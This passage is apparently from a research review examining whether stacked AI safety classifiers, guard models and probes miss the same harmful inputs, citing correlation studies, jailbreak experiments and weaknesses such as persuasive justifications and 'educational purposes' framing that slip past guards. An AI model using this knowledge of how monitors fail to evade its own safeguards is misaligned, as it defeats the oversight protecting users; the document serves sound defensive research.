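Ghanem also argues that a model that tends to produce a certain flaw will tend to miss it when checking, because it produces and checks output by the same standard of what is normal. If so, Llama Guard may miss some of the flaws in a Llama model it is used to check, because the two are related. Ghanem calls the central claim a hypothesis, since nobody has measured it directly across models that build, defend and test.

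Algorithmic monoculture is the situation in which many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. Much of the research on it is about hiring, where an applicant rejected by one popular system may be rejected everywhere. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) simulated a market of up to 20 firms, each of which used a randomly chosen language model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. With 20 firms, about 20% of applicants got no interview. If the firms had ranked applicants at random, the figure would have been 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuited to the job, so not all of the 20% is error. A stack of safety classifiers has the same structure, because a harmful prompt gets through only if every classifier passes it.

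### Language models that make the same mistakes

Most of the evidence for common causes comes from language models answering exam questions or grading text. Guard models and prompted judges are language models too, so they are likely to share misses, but this evidence doesn't measure their shared misses.

Kim and colleagues collected the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions from a Hugging Face leaderboard, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions from Stanford's Helm leaderboard. When two models both got a Helm question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, while random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. On Hugging Face, pairs chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice.

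This agreement was 6.6 points higher on Hugging Face when two models came from the same company, but only 2.2 points higher on Helm. Sharing a base architecture added 7.6 points on Hugging Face, the only leaderboard with that information. The fitted model also implies that two models each one standard deviation more accurate than average agree more than two models of average accuracy, by 13.5 points on Helm and 5 points on Hugging Face.

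The 33% and 13% baselines are probably too low, because some wrong options are more plausible than others. The measure also doesn't apply to safety classifiers that answer only "harmful" or "harmless". Such a classifier can be wrong in only one way on a given input, so two classifiers that both err on it always agree. For a stack, the useful measure is how often both are wrong on the same input.

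Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure that comes closer. It compares the probabilities that two models give to each possible answer, then subtracts the agreement that their accuracy alone would produce. For yes/no verdicts without probabilities, it equals error consistency, κ. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. Models in the more accurate groups made more similar mistakes.

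Harder questions produced only slightly more similar answers, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain the trend. The trend was stronger among models tuned to follow instructions, and switching to a different kind of neural network did not seem enough to reverse it. Goel and colleagues do not identify the cause. The models in these two studies are old, though newer judges show a similar pattern.

A test can also miss shared errors if a language model supplies the answer key. Kim and colleagues found that a model used as a judge marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have made the same mistake. In an example from Goel and colleagues, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a large Llama model's, although the small Qwen scored lower than the Llama on a multiple-choice version of the test (41% against 51%). Language models help to label many safety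 datasets. If the labeller and the classifier both mistake a harmful prompt for a harmless one, the test counts the classifier as correct.

### Panels of judges

In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked ten judges which of two answers was better. Each of five small open models, given two kinds of prompt, served as two judges. On 1,133 pairs of answers from RewardBench, a general test of such judgements, the judges' errors had an average pairwise correlation of 0.21, which makes the ten equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a set of human preferences collected for safety training, they were equivalent to about 2.9.

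They then compared stronger judges on smaller samples of the same two datasets.

| Judges | Average accuracy, RewardBench | Error correlation, RewardBench | Average accuracy, PKU-SafeRLHF | Error correlation, PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 66% | 0.20 | 65% | 0.29 |
| Three Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 | 65% | 0.32 |
| GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 71% | 0.60 |
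| All eleven | 78% | 0.19 | 67% | 0.25 |

The errors of GPT, Claude and Grok overlap the most, even though the models come from three different companies. On RewardBench, the errors of strong judges from different companies had an average correlation (φ) of 0.42, compared with 0.40 for pairs of Gemini models. The correlation between a strong judge and a small open one was only 0.07, partly because φ cannot be high when error rates differ so much. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a majority vote of GPT, Claude and Grok was right 68% of the time, slightly less often than the three models were on average.

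A few wrong labels could produce much of the RewardBench pattern. Suppose 4% of the labels are wrong, and two good judges each err independently on 4% of the pairs. Each judge would then score 92% against the labels, and the φ between their measured errors would be 0.46. A weak judge that is right two times in three would have a φ of only about 0.1 with either good judge. Hossain and colleagues flipped labels at random and saw little change, but they tested only the ten weak judges, whose own errors far outnumber those in the labels.

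PKU-SafeRLHF is the closest of these tests to safety classification, and it is ambiguous in a similar way. When three strong models disagree with the human label on the same pairs, they may share a flaw or a reasonable view of safety that the labellers didn't hold. Choosing the better of two answers is also a different task from deciding whether one text is harmful.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared two kinds of judge that differ about as much as a small classifier and a prompted judge do. It tested two decision models, Jev and Perplexity's Decider, against three general language models that reason before they answer. Decision models return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. All five models graded essays, dialogues and chatbot replies against written criteria, with human ratings as the correct answers.

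For each decision model, Rao and Callison-Burch took its 12 most confident errors on each of seven datasets and compared them with the three general models' verdicts on the same items. The general models gave the same wrong answer as Jev in 242 of 252 verdicts (96%), and as the Decider in 87%. If the errors were independent, the expected rates would be 50% and 48%. These baselines come from how often each general model gave the same wrong answer on other items with the same criterion and human rating, so a tendency to mark harshly doesn't explain the gap.

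These are the most extreme errors, however. Across all of Jev's errors, the excess over the baseline ranged from 9 to 34 points. Where several people had rated an item, they disagreed on 62 of Jev's 72 confident errors, so some of those errors are defensible. Rao and Callison-Burch could not separate the possible causes, which include similar training and rating conventions that the written criteria left out. One known link is that the Decider's training code takes some labels from an OpenAI model closely related to one of the three general judges.

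### Predicting which models fail together

If company names are a poor guide to which models err differently, a developer needs a better one. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tried file compression. They collected 50 answers from each of 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how far text from one model helps to compress text from another:

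distance = (C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))) / max(C(x), C(y))

Here C(x) is the compressed size of text x, and xy is the two texts joined. If two texts compress to 100 and 120 bytes separately and to 220 together, they share nothing and the distance is 1. If they compress to 160 together, the distance is 0.5. Tieman and Markou then scrambled the order of the bytes and removed the part of the distance that scrambled text could explain. The remainder measures how differently two models put text together.

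They compared this with how often each pair of models gave the same wrong answer on ten unrelated benchmarks, after correcting for chance and for tempting wrong options. With accuracy and similarity of meaning held constant, the rank correlation was −0.22 and negative on all ten benchmarks, so pairs of models that write more differently fail together less often. With only accuracy held constant, similarity of meaning barely predicted shared wrong answers.

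A correlation of −0.22 is weak, and the distance without the scrambling correction had a slight correlation in the opposite direction. Tieman and Markou did not test whether company names predict shared failure. They rely on Goel and colleagues and Kim and colleagues for that, and Hossain and colleagues have the most direct comparison. Tieman and Markou also leave open whether choosing models by this distance would make a group more reliable, and none of their benchmarks involves safety classification.

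### A probe that reads the model it protects

Probes have an additional cause of shared failure because they depend on the model they are supposed to check. Developers hope that a model still recognises the harm internally when it answers a harmful request, so that a probe can catch what the model failed to refuse. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026) tested this in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* by running 38 probes on 15 open models and comparing them with each model's own refusals.

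A model's refusal can be treated as classifying a prompt as harmful. On 1,712 harmful prompts reworded to look harmless and 536 harmless prompts reworded to look harmful, the typical model refused 32% of the harmful prompts and 4.5% of the harmless ones. For each model, Mishra and colleagues set every probe's threshold so that it flagged as many harmless prompts as the model refused.

| Classifier | Harmful prompts caught |
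|---|---|
| The model's own refusal | 32% |
| Latent Guard, a published probe, reading the end of the request | 23% |
| Linear probe with more training data, reading the end of the request | 32% |
| Small neural classifier that sees only the text | 35% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 40% |
| Latent Guard, reading the point just before the reply | 44% |

The probe in the last row looks like the best classifier, but by that point the activations already reflect whether the model is about to refuse. To check what a probe was following, Mishra and colleagues used prompts on which two models, A and B, disagreed:

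Π = AUROC_A + AUROC_B − 1

where AUROC_A measures how well the probe on A predicts A's refusals on those prompts, and AUROC_B does the same for B. A refuses exactly the prompts that B answers. If both probes responded only to the prompt and ranked the prompts identically, any success at predicting A's refusals would be an equal failure at predicting B's, and Π would be 0. For Latent Guard, Π was 0.04 at the end of the request and 0.23 just before the reply. A direct reading of each model's probability of starting with a refusal gave 0.45.

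Of the 38 probes, only those that tracked the model's own decision whether to answer clearly outperformed its refusals. Part of their advantage came from the way the researchers counted refusals, which was to search for stock phrases. An audit of 135 replies to harmful prompts that this search had counted as answers found that only 13 gave harmful help. Most of the others were partial answers, sanitised answers or refusals in other words. So a probe that reads the model just before it replies is largely detecting the coming refusal, and will tend to miss harmful prompts that the model is fully willing to answer.

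Probes that read the end of the request were more independent of the model's decision, but mostly no better than classifiers that see only the text. The exception was harmful requests with a persuasive justification, where a linear probe trained on 2,000 examples of each kind ranked prompts better than a comparable text-only classifier in all 15 models, so the activations contained some useful information.

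Llama Guard 3 doesn't read the protected model, yet its flag rate was about four times as high on harmful prompts the model had refused as on those it had answered. The test set had 750 harmful prompts with a persuasive justification. Each of the three models that Mishra and colleagues examined closely answered between 366 and 568 of these prompts that Llama Guard 3 and both versions of Latent Guard had all missed. The persuasive wording evidently defeats classifiers that have no direct connection to each other.

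The experiment covers simple probes on models of up to 32 billion parameters, but not designs that weigh many tokens, such as the ones Google built for Gemini. Two probes on one model also do not necessarily fail together much more than other safeguards do. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's tests, such a pair had the highest φ of any pair, 0.646, but that was only 0.026 above the value predicted from the difficulty of the requests.

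### Different policies, different errors

Results from exams and grading may overstate how similar safety classifiers' errors are. Developers all train towards the same right answer to an exam question, but their safety classifiers follow different policies. ShieldGemma's policy, for example, is much narrower than that of OpenAI's moderation service. Many apparent misses occur because a classifier correctly applies a narrower policy, and another developer's classifier may well catch those texts.

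*HaloGuard 2.0* (2026), which describes a guard model that checks responses, found enough wrong labels and policy disagreements among the model's benchmark errors to remove them before learning from the rest. It identified them by comparing the errors with its own written rules. Labelling decisions can also change a classifier's behaviour a great deal. Relabelling 19,033 borderline responses as safe, without adding matching unsafe examples, halved the model's false-alarm rate but lowered recall by 17 points.

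Classifiers that share one cause of failure don't always make the same errors. Fomin's Llama and Qwen probes had the same training data, and the ProtectAI and Deepset detectors had the same base model, but the two classifiers in each pair made very different errors.

But policy differences help less than they seem to. If classifier B catches what classifier A misses only because B's rules are stricter, adding B also flags texts that A's rules allow, and A's developer could get much the same result by tightening its own policy. Different policies also can't explain misses on texts that both developers forbid. The misses of Qwen3Guard and gpt-oss-120b overlapped on BELLS-O's fairly clear-cut prompts, although policies may differ on some of its subjects, such as academic cheating. A cleaner test would count the misses that classifiers share on prompts that every developer's policy forbids.

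## Whether safety classifiers miss the same inputs

The three views imply different answers to this question. If classifiers mostly learn their training datasets, two of them should share misses only to the extent that their training data overlap. If general ability matters most, capable classifiers should share misses only on the few inputs that even a capable reader gets wrong. If failures have common causes, classifiers should share more misses than the difficulty of the inputs can explain.

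Two classifiers may miss the same input because they share a weakness, because the input is hard for any classifier, or because its label is wrong or disputed. Adding a second classifier that is built differently helps with a shared weakness, but hard inputs need better classifiers, and disputed labels need a policy decision.

### How often classifiers reach the same verdict

Comparing classifiers' verdicts is easier than comparing their errors, because it doesn't require labels. In *Navigating the Sea of LLM Evaluation*, Gugg, Niederländer and colleagues (2026) took the classifiers that come with four well-known safety benchmarks and ran all four on the replies of five chat models. Perspective API scores toxic language. ToxiGen's classifier detects implicit hate towards groups of people, HarmBench's decides whether a reply carries out a harmful request, and DoNotAnswer's detects refusals.

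The classifiers rarely agreed. In 22 of 24 comparisons (six pairs on four benchmarks), κ was below 0.20, and many values were close to zero. The exceptions were HarmBench's and DoNotAnswer's classifiers on the HarmBench replies, at 0.38, and Perspective and ToxiGen's classifier on a set of toxic and non-toxic prompts, at 0.33. Gugg and colleagues attribute these two exceptions to shared training data or similar designs. A simpler explanation is that the classifiers in each pair measure nearly the same thing. HarmBench's and DoNotAnswer's both check whether the model complied, and Perspective and ToxiGen's both assess language.

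κ is also low whenever two classifiers flag very different shares of the texts. HarmBench's classifier flagged about 36% of the replies to its own benchmark, averaged over the five chat models. If Perspective flagged 1% of them, κ could not exceed 0.04 even if HarmBench's classifier had flagged all of those too. A reply can explain a crime in perfectly polite language, so the two should disagree.

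*Vicarious Offense and Noise Audit of Offensive Speech Classifiers* avoids most of this problem because its classifiers all had roughly the same task. Weerasooriya, Zampieri and colleagues (2023) ran nine classifiers of offensive language on three million YouTube comments, a million each from the channels of CNN, Fox News and MSNBC. Fleiss' κ, which extends Cohen's κ to more than two raters, was 0.27, 0.25 and 0.22 on the three channels. Nearly half of the comments were flagged by no classifier, about 17.5% by exactly one, and 0.03% by all nine. So about one comment in six would be removed only if a platform had chosen the one classifier that flagged it.

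Weerasooriya and colleagues fine-tuned eight of the nine classifiers from the same base model, BERT-large, each on a different dataset. The disagreement among those eight must therefore come mainly from the datasets and their labels, which fits the dataset view. But the audit had no labels for the three million comments, so it can't show which verdicts were errors or whether all nine classifiers missed some of the same offensive comments.

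Low agreement between two classifiers' verdicts is therefore poor evidence that their errors are independent. The table shows two invented pairs of classifiers, each tested on 1,000 texts.

| Of 1,000 texts | Pair 1 | Pair 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful texts | 100 | 500 |
| Harmful texts each classifier misses | 40 | 25 |
| Harmful texts both miss | 40 | about 1 |
| Harmless texts each classifier flags | 100 | 0 |
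| Harmless texts both flag | 0 | 0 |
| κ between verdicts | 0.26 | 0.90 |
| φ between misses | 1 | about 0 |

The classifiers in pair 1 agree about as poorly as those in the YouTube audit, yet they miss exactly the same harmful texts. They disagree only because they flag different harmless texts. The classifiers in pair 2 agree almost perfectly, and their few misses are independent. Someone who chose which classifiers to stack by looking for low agreement would pick pair 1, even though its second classifier catches no harmful texts that the first misses.

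φ can be similarly misleading when one classifier flags too much and the other too little. Hu subtracted each model's miss rate from its false-alarm rate, averaged across datasets, and got +0.77 for Llama-3.1-8B, which flags nearly everything, and −0.44 for OLMo-2-7B, which flags little. Neither result depended on the random seed. Their miss rates were so far apart that φ between their misses could not exceed 0.27, even if OLMo missed everything that Llama missed. A low φ here would reflect how readily each model flags inputs and would not mean that they understand harm differently.

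Guard models agree more than the toxicity classifiers do. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026) put 346 harmful questions to five chat models, with and without supporting documents, and used three guard models to check the replies. κ was 0.66 between Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, and 0.47 and 0.48 for the two pairs that included ShieldGemma. The guard models flagged similar shares of the replies overall, between 14% and 20%, but the shares differed by subject. ShieldGemma flagged 0.2% of the replies about fraud, while the other two flagged about 15%. It flagged 33% of the replies about chemical weapons, about twice as many as Llama Guard 3.

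### Counting errors item by item

Qwen3Guard and gpt-oss-120b share 33 misses on BELLS-O, for a φ of 0.49. The largest possible φ is 0.87 because their miss rates differ slightly.

*RAG-Safety-Bench* gives a rougher estimate. Each question has a reference answer, so Indira Saravanan and Fraser could check whether a reply contained the harmful information. On average about 24% of replies did, but two or more of the three guard models flagged only 17% of replies. So at least a quarter of the replies with the harmful information got past two or more of the guard models. When they read such replies, they found two main kinds. Some described historical events or nonviolent crimes and probably deserved a flag. Others gave the information with a statement that it was for educational purposes only.

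That second kind looks like a common weakness. It resembles the refusal shortcut that Feng and colleagues found, in which a guard model treats cautious wording as a sign that a reply is harmless. In the worst settings they tested, added refusals flipped up to 59% of WildGuard's correct verdicts and up to 39% of Llama Guard 3 1B's. These rates are for each model separately, so they don't show whether the same replies flipped both models' verdicts.

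Guard models may also share a weakness on harmless text. The error analysis in *GLiGuard* (2026) reports false alarms on figurative phrases such as "burn it down". The first version of *HaloGuard 2.0* flagged "kill the lights" and "crack" used to mean a pastry. Different developers built the two models, but both reacted to words usually associated with harm.

Scores on a single dataset can show that many guard models struggle with the same material, even without published verdicts on each item. *HaloGuard 2.0* gathers F1 scores for a range of guard models on six datasets of replies. Llama Guard 3 and 4, WildGuard, NemoGuard, PolyGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard each had their lowest score on SafeRLHF. The best guard model other than HaloGuard scored 70.5 there. About 55% of the SafeRLHF replies count as unsafe, so a classifier that flagged every reply would score 71.

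Llama Guard 3 scored 45 and ShieldGemma 9B scored 44. Unless their flags were less accurate than random ones, each must have missed more than 60% of the unsafe replies, so both missed at least a quarter of them, however their errors were correlated. The text is probably not too hard to classify, because HaloGuard, with only 0.8 billion parameters, scored 81.7 after training on examples modelled on its own errors, including errors on these six datasets. The other guard models may have scored lower because their training lacked something, or because SafeRLHF's labellers used a different standard for what counts as unsafe. F1 scores don't distinguish between these explanations.

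*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) comes closer to measuring this, since it scores four classifiers (Aegis-Guard, Llama Guard 3, HarmBench's classifier and JailJudge) on the same replies against human labels. The replies came from four chat models, in answer to plain harmful requests and several kinds of attack. On a balanced sample of 2,746 replies, the classifiers did little better than guessing. Three of them were right on 51% to 59% of all replies, but each was right on only 17% to 30% of the replies that the other three classifiers all got wrong. If their errors were independent, each would have been as accurate on those replies as on the rest.

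The paper concludes that the classifiers share systematic failures, but the result could also arise if they tend to flag most replies. Suppose each classifier flags 80% of replies regardless of content and independently of the others. On a balanced set, each is right half of the time. When three of them are wrong about a reply, there is a 98% chance that the reply is harmless, because these classifiers err mostly on harmless replies. The fourth is then right only 21% of the time, which is within the reported range. Separate figures for harmful and harmless replies would distinguish the two explanations.

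A shared tendency to flag is quite likely in this sample because its builders kept only replies that a fifth judge had already called harmful. People then rated 1,437 of them harmful and 5,205 harmless, so the fifth judge had wrongly flagged all 5,205 harmless replies. The near-random accuracy therefore applies to difficult replies, not everyday moderation, and the sample excludes any harmful replies that the fifth judge missed.

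### Seven safeguards, attacked one at a time

Alotaibi and Ahmed tried to separate shared weaknesses from difficult requests by experiment. They put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B. Two check the surface of a prompt. One of these is a filter that blocks wording to which Vicuna assigns low probability, and the other is a statistic that detects odd strings without using a model. Two more are probes, one on a middle layer of Vicuna and one on an early layer. The fifth is a guard model with 8 billion parameters. The last two change how Vicuna answers. One is a system prompt that encourages it to refuse, and the other is an aggregator that has it answer several slightly altered copies of the prompt and returns a reply from the majority.

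They took their 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public test set, and used an automated attack to reword each one so that it would get past one safeguard at a time. They did this in three runs with different random choices. An automatic grader then recorded which attempts drew a harmful reply from Vicuna.

If two safeguards share a weakness, the same requests should succeed against both. For the 15 pairs without the guard model, φ between the records of which requests succeeded ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. These correlations may not indicate much shared weakness, because the records from three runs of the attack against Vicuna with no safeguard correlated with one another at similar levels (0.66, 0.64 and 0.56, or 0.62 on average).

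Two runs against an unprotected model can't share a safeguard's weakness, so their correlation must come from the requests, the attack, the chat model and the grader. These factors can also contribute to the other correlations. Five of the 15 pairs exceeded 0.62, by 0.026 at most, while the three runs without a safeguard differed from one another by 0.094. The two probes had the largest excess. They read the same model and were trained on the same examples, so they were the pair most likely to fail together.

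The six pairs with the guard model had much lower values, from 0.01 to 0.11. The guard model let through only 3% of the requests in this test, so its record was nearly constant and couldn't correlate strongly with anything. The low values are therefore not a sign of unusual independence.

After controlling for the difficulty of the requests, the average φ for the 15 pairs was 0.171 on Vicuna and a similar 0.187 on a second chat model, Llama-2-7b-chat, which refuses far more readily. The control removed 71% of the average φ on Vicuna but only 34% on Llama-2, mainly because Llama-2 started with a lower average φ, 0.285.

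The attack succeeded against unprotected Llama-2 on only about 15 of the 100 requests, compared with 74 for Vicuna. With so few successes, a few requests can change φ considerably, and the three control values were 0.50, 0.24 and 0.17. After two runs, the control was 0.50 and every pair of safeguards was below it, which would have appeared to confirm the Vicuna result, but that pattern did not hold after the third run. Alotaibi and Ahmed also repeated the experiment on Vicuna using a different type of automated attack. Only one of the 15 pairs exceeded the control, by 0.03, and difficulty accounted for 48% of the association.

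The experiment measures difficulty by how readily the chat model gives a harmful answer, which differs from how hard a request is to recognise as harmful. A request for instructions can be easy for any classifier to flag even if Vicuna answers it readily. The experiment therefore shows that most of the apparent overlap came from the chat model and the choice of requests, but it gives much weaker evidence about whether certain texts defeat classifiers in general.

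### The same 800 prompts for every safeguard

The attack had worded each request differently for each safeguard, so Alotaibi and Ahmed also pooled the final prompts from all eight attack runs, seven against safeguards and one against unprotected Vicuna. They then tested all 800 prompts on each safeguard and again on unprotected Vicuna.

| Safeguard | Prompts blocked, of 800 | Share with a harmful reply | φ with unprotected Vicuna |
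|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood filter | 0 | 73.5% | 1.000 |
| Early-layer probe | 0 | 73.5% | 1.000 |
| Odd-string statistic | 7 | 72.8% | 0.981 |
| Middle-layer probe | 30 | 71.1% | 0.942 |
| System prompt encouraging refusal | 0 | 71.3% | 0.645 |
| Aggregator | 0 | 57.0% | 0.440 |
| Guard model | 786 | 1.4% | 0.071 |
| None | 0 | 73.5% | |

The first four safeguards changed almost nothing. The φ of 1.000 between the likelihood filter and the early-layer probe only compares Vicuna's record with itself. If a miss means failing to flag a harmful prompt, both safeguards missed every one, so φ is undefined.

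This result depends on the thresholds. At the 1% setting, the reworded prompts scored as harmless. A stricter threshold would presumably make the four safeguards block more, and they might then differ in which prompts they miss. It would also increase false alarms, which were already common with the middle-layer probe.

The last column also largely predicts how similar two safeguards will look. In 18 of the 21 pairs, at most one safeguard changed how Vicuna generated its reply or blocked most of the prompts. For these pairs, φ was within 0.04 of the smaller of the two safeguards' values in that column. For example, a safeguard that does nothing will correlate with the aggregator at about 0.44, because it has the same record as unprotected Vicuna. Only the three pairs among the system prompt, the aggregator and the guard model could show anything beyond this, and their φ was at most 0.055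 lower than the rule predicts.

On Llama-2, the middle-layer probe blocked 514 of the 800 prompts, but its φ with the unprotected model was 0.965 because it mostly blocked prompts that would not have drawn a harmful reply anyway. The odd-string statistic blocked only 295 but had a φ of 0.52, so many of the prompts it blocked would have drawn harmful replies. The number of prompts a safeguard blocks therefore doesn't show how much protection it adds or whether that protection duplicates another safeguard's.

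The experiment is limited as evidence about current classifiers. Both chat models date from 2023 and have 7 billion parameters. The shared-prompt test ran only once, so nobody knows how much its figures would vary. The stack had one guard model and no prompted judge, so the study never compared two classifiers of the kind a company would now be most likely to combine. φ is also uninformative for a safeguard that blocks nearly everything, so the method works better on weak safeguards than on strong ones. Even so, the experiment gives reason for caution about raw correlations, including the 0.49 for Qwen3Guard and gpt-oss-120b, which has no control for difficulty. Correlations measured one pair at a time also do not predict a whole stack's performance, and the assembled safeguards let through more than their separate records implied.

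### When people disagree about the label

Any count of shared misses depends on which inputs people judge harmful, and people often disagree about which comments are toxic. In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, Kumar, Kelley and colleagues (2021) asked 17,280 people in the United States to rate 107,620 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan. Five people rated each comment, and they were not unanimous on 85% of the comments. The researchers deliberately included more of the kinds of comments that had divided people in a pilot, so this share is higher than it would be for random comments.

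The pilot compared people's ratings with Perspective's scores. Raters agreed 90% of the time on comments that Perspective scored below 0.1 and 80% of the time on those above 0.9, but only about 65% of the time in some of the ranges between. So people disagree most about comments near a typical threshold, where a classifier's verdict is also least certain. Some of the disagreement is systematic. People who identified as LGBTQ+ had 1.64 times the odds of rating a comment as toxic, with other factors held constant.

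If 60% of the public would call a comment toxic, a panel of five people chosen at random would still label it harmless by majority vote about 32% of the time. When that happens, two classifiers that both follow the public's majority view appear to share an error. Disputed labels therefore raise φ just as wrong ones do, and they raise it most for classifiers that agree with the public.

Both casual and trained raters disagree. Weerasooriya and colleagues had people of different political leanings rate 2,310 comments from their audit. Democrats and independents agreed most closely, with a κ of only 0.43, but no group agreed that well with any classifier. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) had three trained native speakers label each of 540,000 tweets using Twitter's own definition of hate speech. Even these annotators agreed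 only moderately on which tweets met it.

Classifiers, like people, have trouble telling hateful tweets from ones that are only offensive. Tonneau and colleagues took the best available classifier for each of eight languages and looked at the 0.5% of tweets it scored as most hateful. On average, 38% of these were offensive but did not attack a protected group, so they were false alarms under Twitter's policy. A second classifier would probably misclassify many of the same tweets. The classifiers had still learned something about hate, since more than half of the hateful tweets ranked among the top few per cent of scores.

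### When a model does the grading

Researchers often use an automatic grader instead of human raters to judge chat models' replies, which adds errors of its own. *A Coin Flip for Safety* tested four classifiers that researchers use as graders, and their accuracy varied with the chat model, the kind of attack and the subject. HarmBench's classifier correctly classified 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's replies to plain harmful requests and 58% of those from a larger Gemma model. Moving the threshold did not help much. JailJudge's AUROC on Llama's replies ranged from 0.48 to 0.64, depending on the attack.

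Grading errors can raise or lower φ, depending on whether the classifiers share them. Suppose two classifiers miss exactly the same 10% of harmful inputs, so that φ is 1. If a grader then gets 5% of the results wrong at random, independently for each classifier, the measured φ falls to 0.61. A grader that misjudges certain replies every time raises φ if those replies appear in both classifiers' records. Averaging over more runs reduces the random errors but not the consistent ones.

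Alotaibi and Ahmed measured the noise from the grader and from the attack more carefully than most. When they gave their grader the same reply twice, its verdict on whether the reply was harmful changed in 4.7% of cases. They had it judge every distinct reply five times, took the majority verdict, and gave identical replies the same label. Two sets of judgements on the same replies then correlated at 0.93, compared with 0.62 between two runs of the attack, so most of the noise in that control came from the attack.

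The grader's consistent errors are harder to assess. It refused to grade 240 of about 8,000 replies, and a second grader from a different developer judged 167 of those harmful. The two graders agreed only fairly or moderately on a sample of other replies (κ from 0.33 to 0.59). One researcher then labelled 618 replies without seeing the automatic labels, mostly ones on which the grader had given inconsistent verdicts or declined to answer. The researcher judged 494 harmful, compared with 402 under those labels. Replacing the grader's labels with the researcher's lowered the control from 0.62 to 0.59, and no pair of safeguards without the guard model exceeded it. The main result therefore held, although it rests on a single annotator for the hardest replies.

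### Different policies and wrong labels

Even when a grader makes no mistakes, a classifier may have learned a different rule from the one the grader applies. ShieldGemma has a low flag rate for fraud in *RAG-Safety-Bench* because its policy covers only dangerous content, harassment, hate and sexual material. Policy coverage can raise or lower φ. Suppose that 20% of a dataset's harmful texts concern fraud, and that two classifiers each independently miss 5% of the texts their policies cover. If neither policy covers fraud, each classifier misses 24% of the harmful texts and φ is 0.79. If only one policy covers it, φ is 0. The classifiers apply their own policies equally well in both cases, so the difference in φ comes entirely from what those policies cover.

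Some labels are wrong. *HaloGuard 2.0* reviews 3,107 test errors from an intermediate version of its model. It judges 66.6% to be real errors and attributes 19.4% to wrong labels and 18.1% to policy disagreements, with some errors counted under both. *GLiGuard* also attributes a substantial share of its model's apparent errors to ambiguous or wrong labels, such as "safe" labels on prompts that asked about lethal methods or described a planned theft. Developers have an interest in blaming the labels, but up to a third of a good classifier's errors may still depend on the label or the policy.

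That gives a rough way to judge the overlap between Qwen3Guard and gpt-oss-120b on BELLS-O. If a third of Qwen3Guard's 56 misses came from bad labels or a difference in policy, and gpt-oss-120b shared all of them, they would account for about 19 of the 33 shared misses. Fourteen would remain, compared with about two expected by chance. BELLS-O leaves out borderline prompts, so the number of doubtful labels is probably lower and the remainder larger. Some categories were hard for every system, which could explain part of the remainder. But doubtful labels alone are unlikely to explain why a guard model and a judge from different companies so often miss the same prompts.

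## Whether results on ordinary data predict results under attack

People who want harmful help from a chatbot word their prompts to get past its safety classifier, and they can keep trying until one works, but nobody worded the plain BELLS-O prompts to get past Qwen3Guard or gpt-oss-120b. A classifier that misses 5% of a fixed test set might miss far more of what these people send, or it might do nearly as well.

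### Averages and selected inputs

Let θ(x) again be the probability that a classifier misses harmful text x. Under ordinary shift, the texts that arrive have nothing to do with the classifier's weaknesses, and its miss rate is an average:

miss rate = Σ P(x) · θ(x)

where P(x) is the share of harmful traffic that consists of text x. The average changes when the traffic does, for example when users start pasting in whole codebases. But a company can estimate it by labelling a random sample of its own traffic, and the estimate is a reasonable forecast for the following week.

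An attacker chooses x because θ(x) is high. Suppose an attacker tries k wordings of one request, and each gets through independently of the others. The chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − θ(x₁)) × (1 − θ(x₂)) × … × (1 − θ(x_k))

As k grows, the average matters less, and the result depends on whether any wording works at all.

A classifier that does better on an ordinary test set can do worse against a persistent attacker. For example, hypothetical classifier A misses 5% of the wordings of any request. Hypothetical classifier B misses every wording of one request in ten, perhaps because its policy doesn't cover the subject, and catches every wording of the others. On a test set with one wording per request, A misses 5% and B misses 10%. If an attacker tries 20 wordings of each request, A lets at least one through for 64% of the requests, while B still fails on only 10%.

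Many published results "under attack" fall between these two situations. A list of known jailbreaks contains wordings that once worked on some system, but nobody picked them to beat the classifier under test. The miss rate on such a list is still an average, just over more hostile inputs.

### Nine test sets for one kind of misuse

Kramár and colleagues tested 16 classifiers that detect hacking requests (13 probes and three prompted judges) on nine datasets, ranging from everyday traffic to deliberately disguised requests.

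| Test set | Contents | Similar examples in the probes' training data |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday requests | Short, harmless coding requests | Yes |
| Security questions | Harmless questions that resemble attacks, such as how a famous breach happened | Yes |
| Long harmless prompts | Everyday coding requests inside about 900,000 tokens of public code | No |
| Security conversations | Harmless exchanges over several turns | Yes |
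| Plain attacks | Short harmful requests that security experts collected | Yes |
| Long attacks | Harmful requests before, after or among large amounts of code | No |
| Escalating conversations | Exchanges that begin innocently and turn malicious | Yes, but only 41 |
| Known jailbreaks | Plain attacks altered by publicly known methods | No |
| Red teaming | Plain attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote as stories | No |

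Even the test sets with similar examples in the training data involve some ordinary distribution shift. For instance, the everyday requests in the training data came from one Google product, and those in the test data came from another.

The weighted error that Kramár and colleagues minimised to set the probes' thresholds is

weighted error = Σ wᵢ · eᵢ / Σ wᵢ

where eᵢ is the error rate on set i. The weight wᵢ is 50 for false alarms on everyday traffic, 5 for misses and 2 for false alarms on harmless security questions. They set the thresholds on separate validation data, which held only everyday requests and plain attacks. For that choice, the formula reduces to (50F + 5M)/55, with F the false-alarm rate and M the miss rate.

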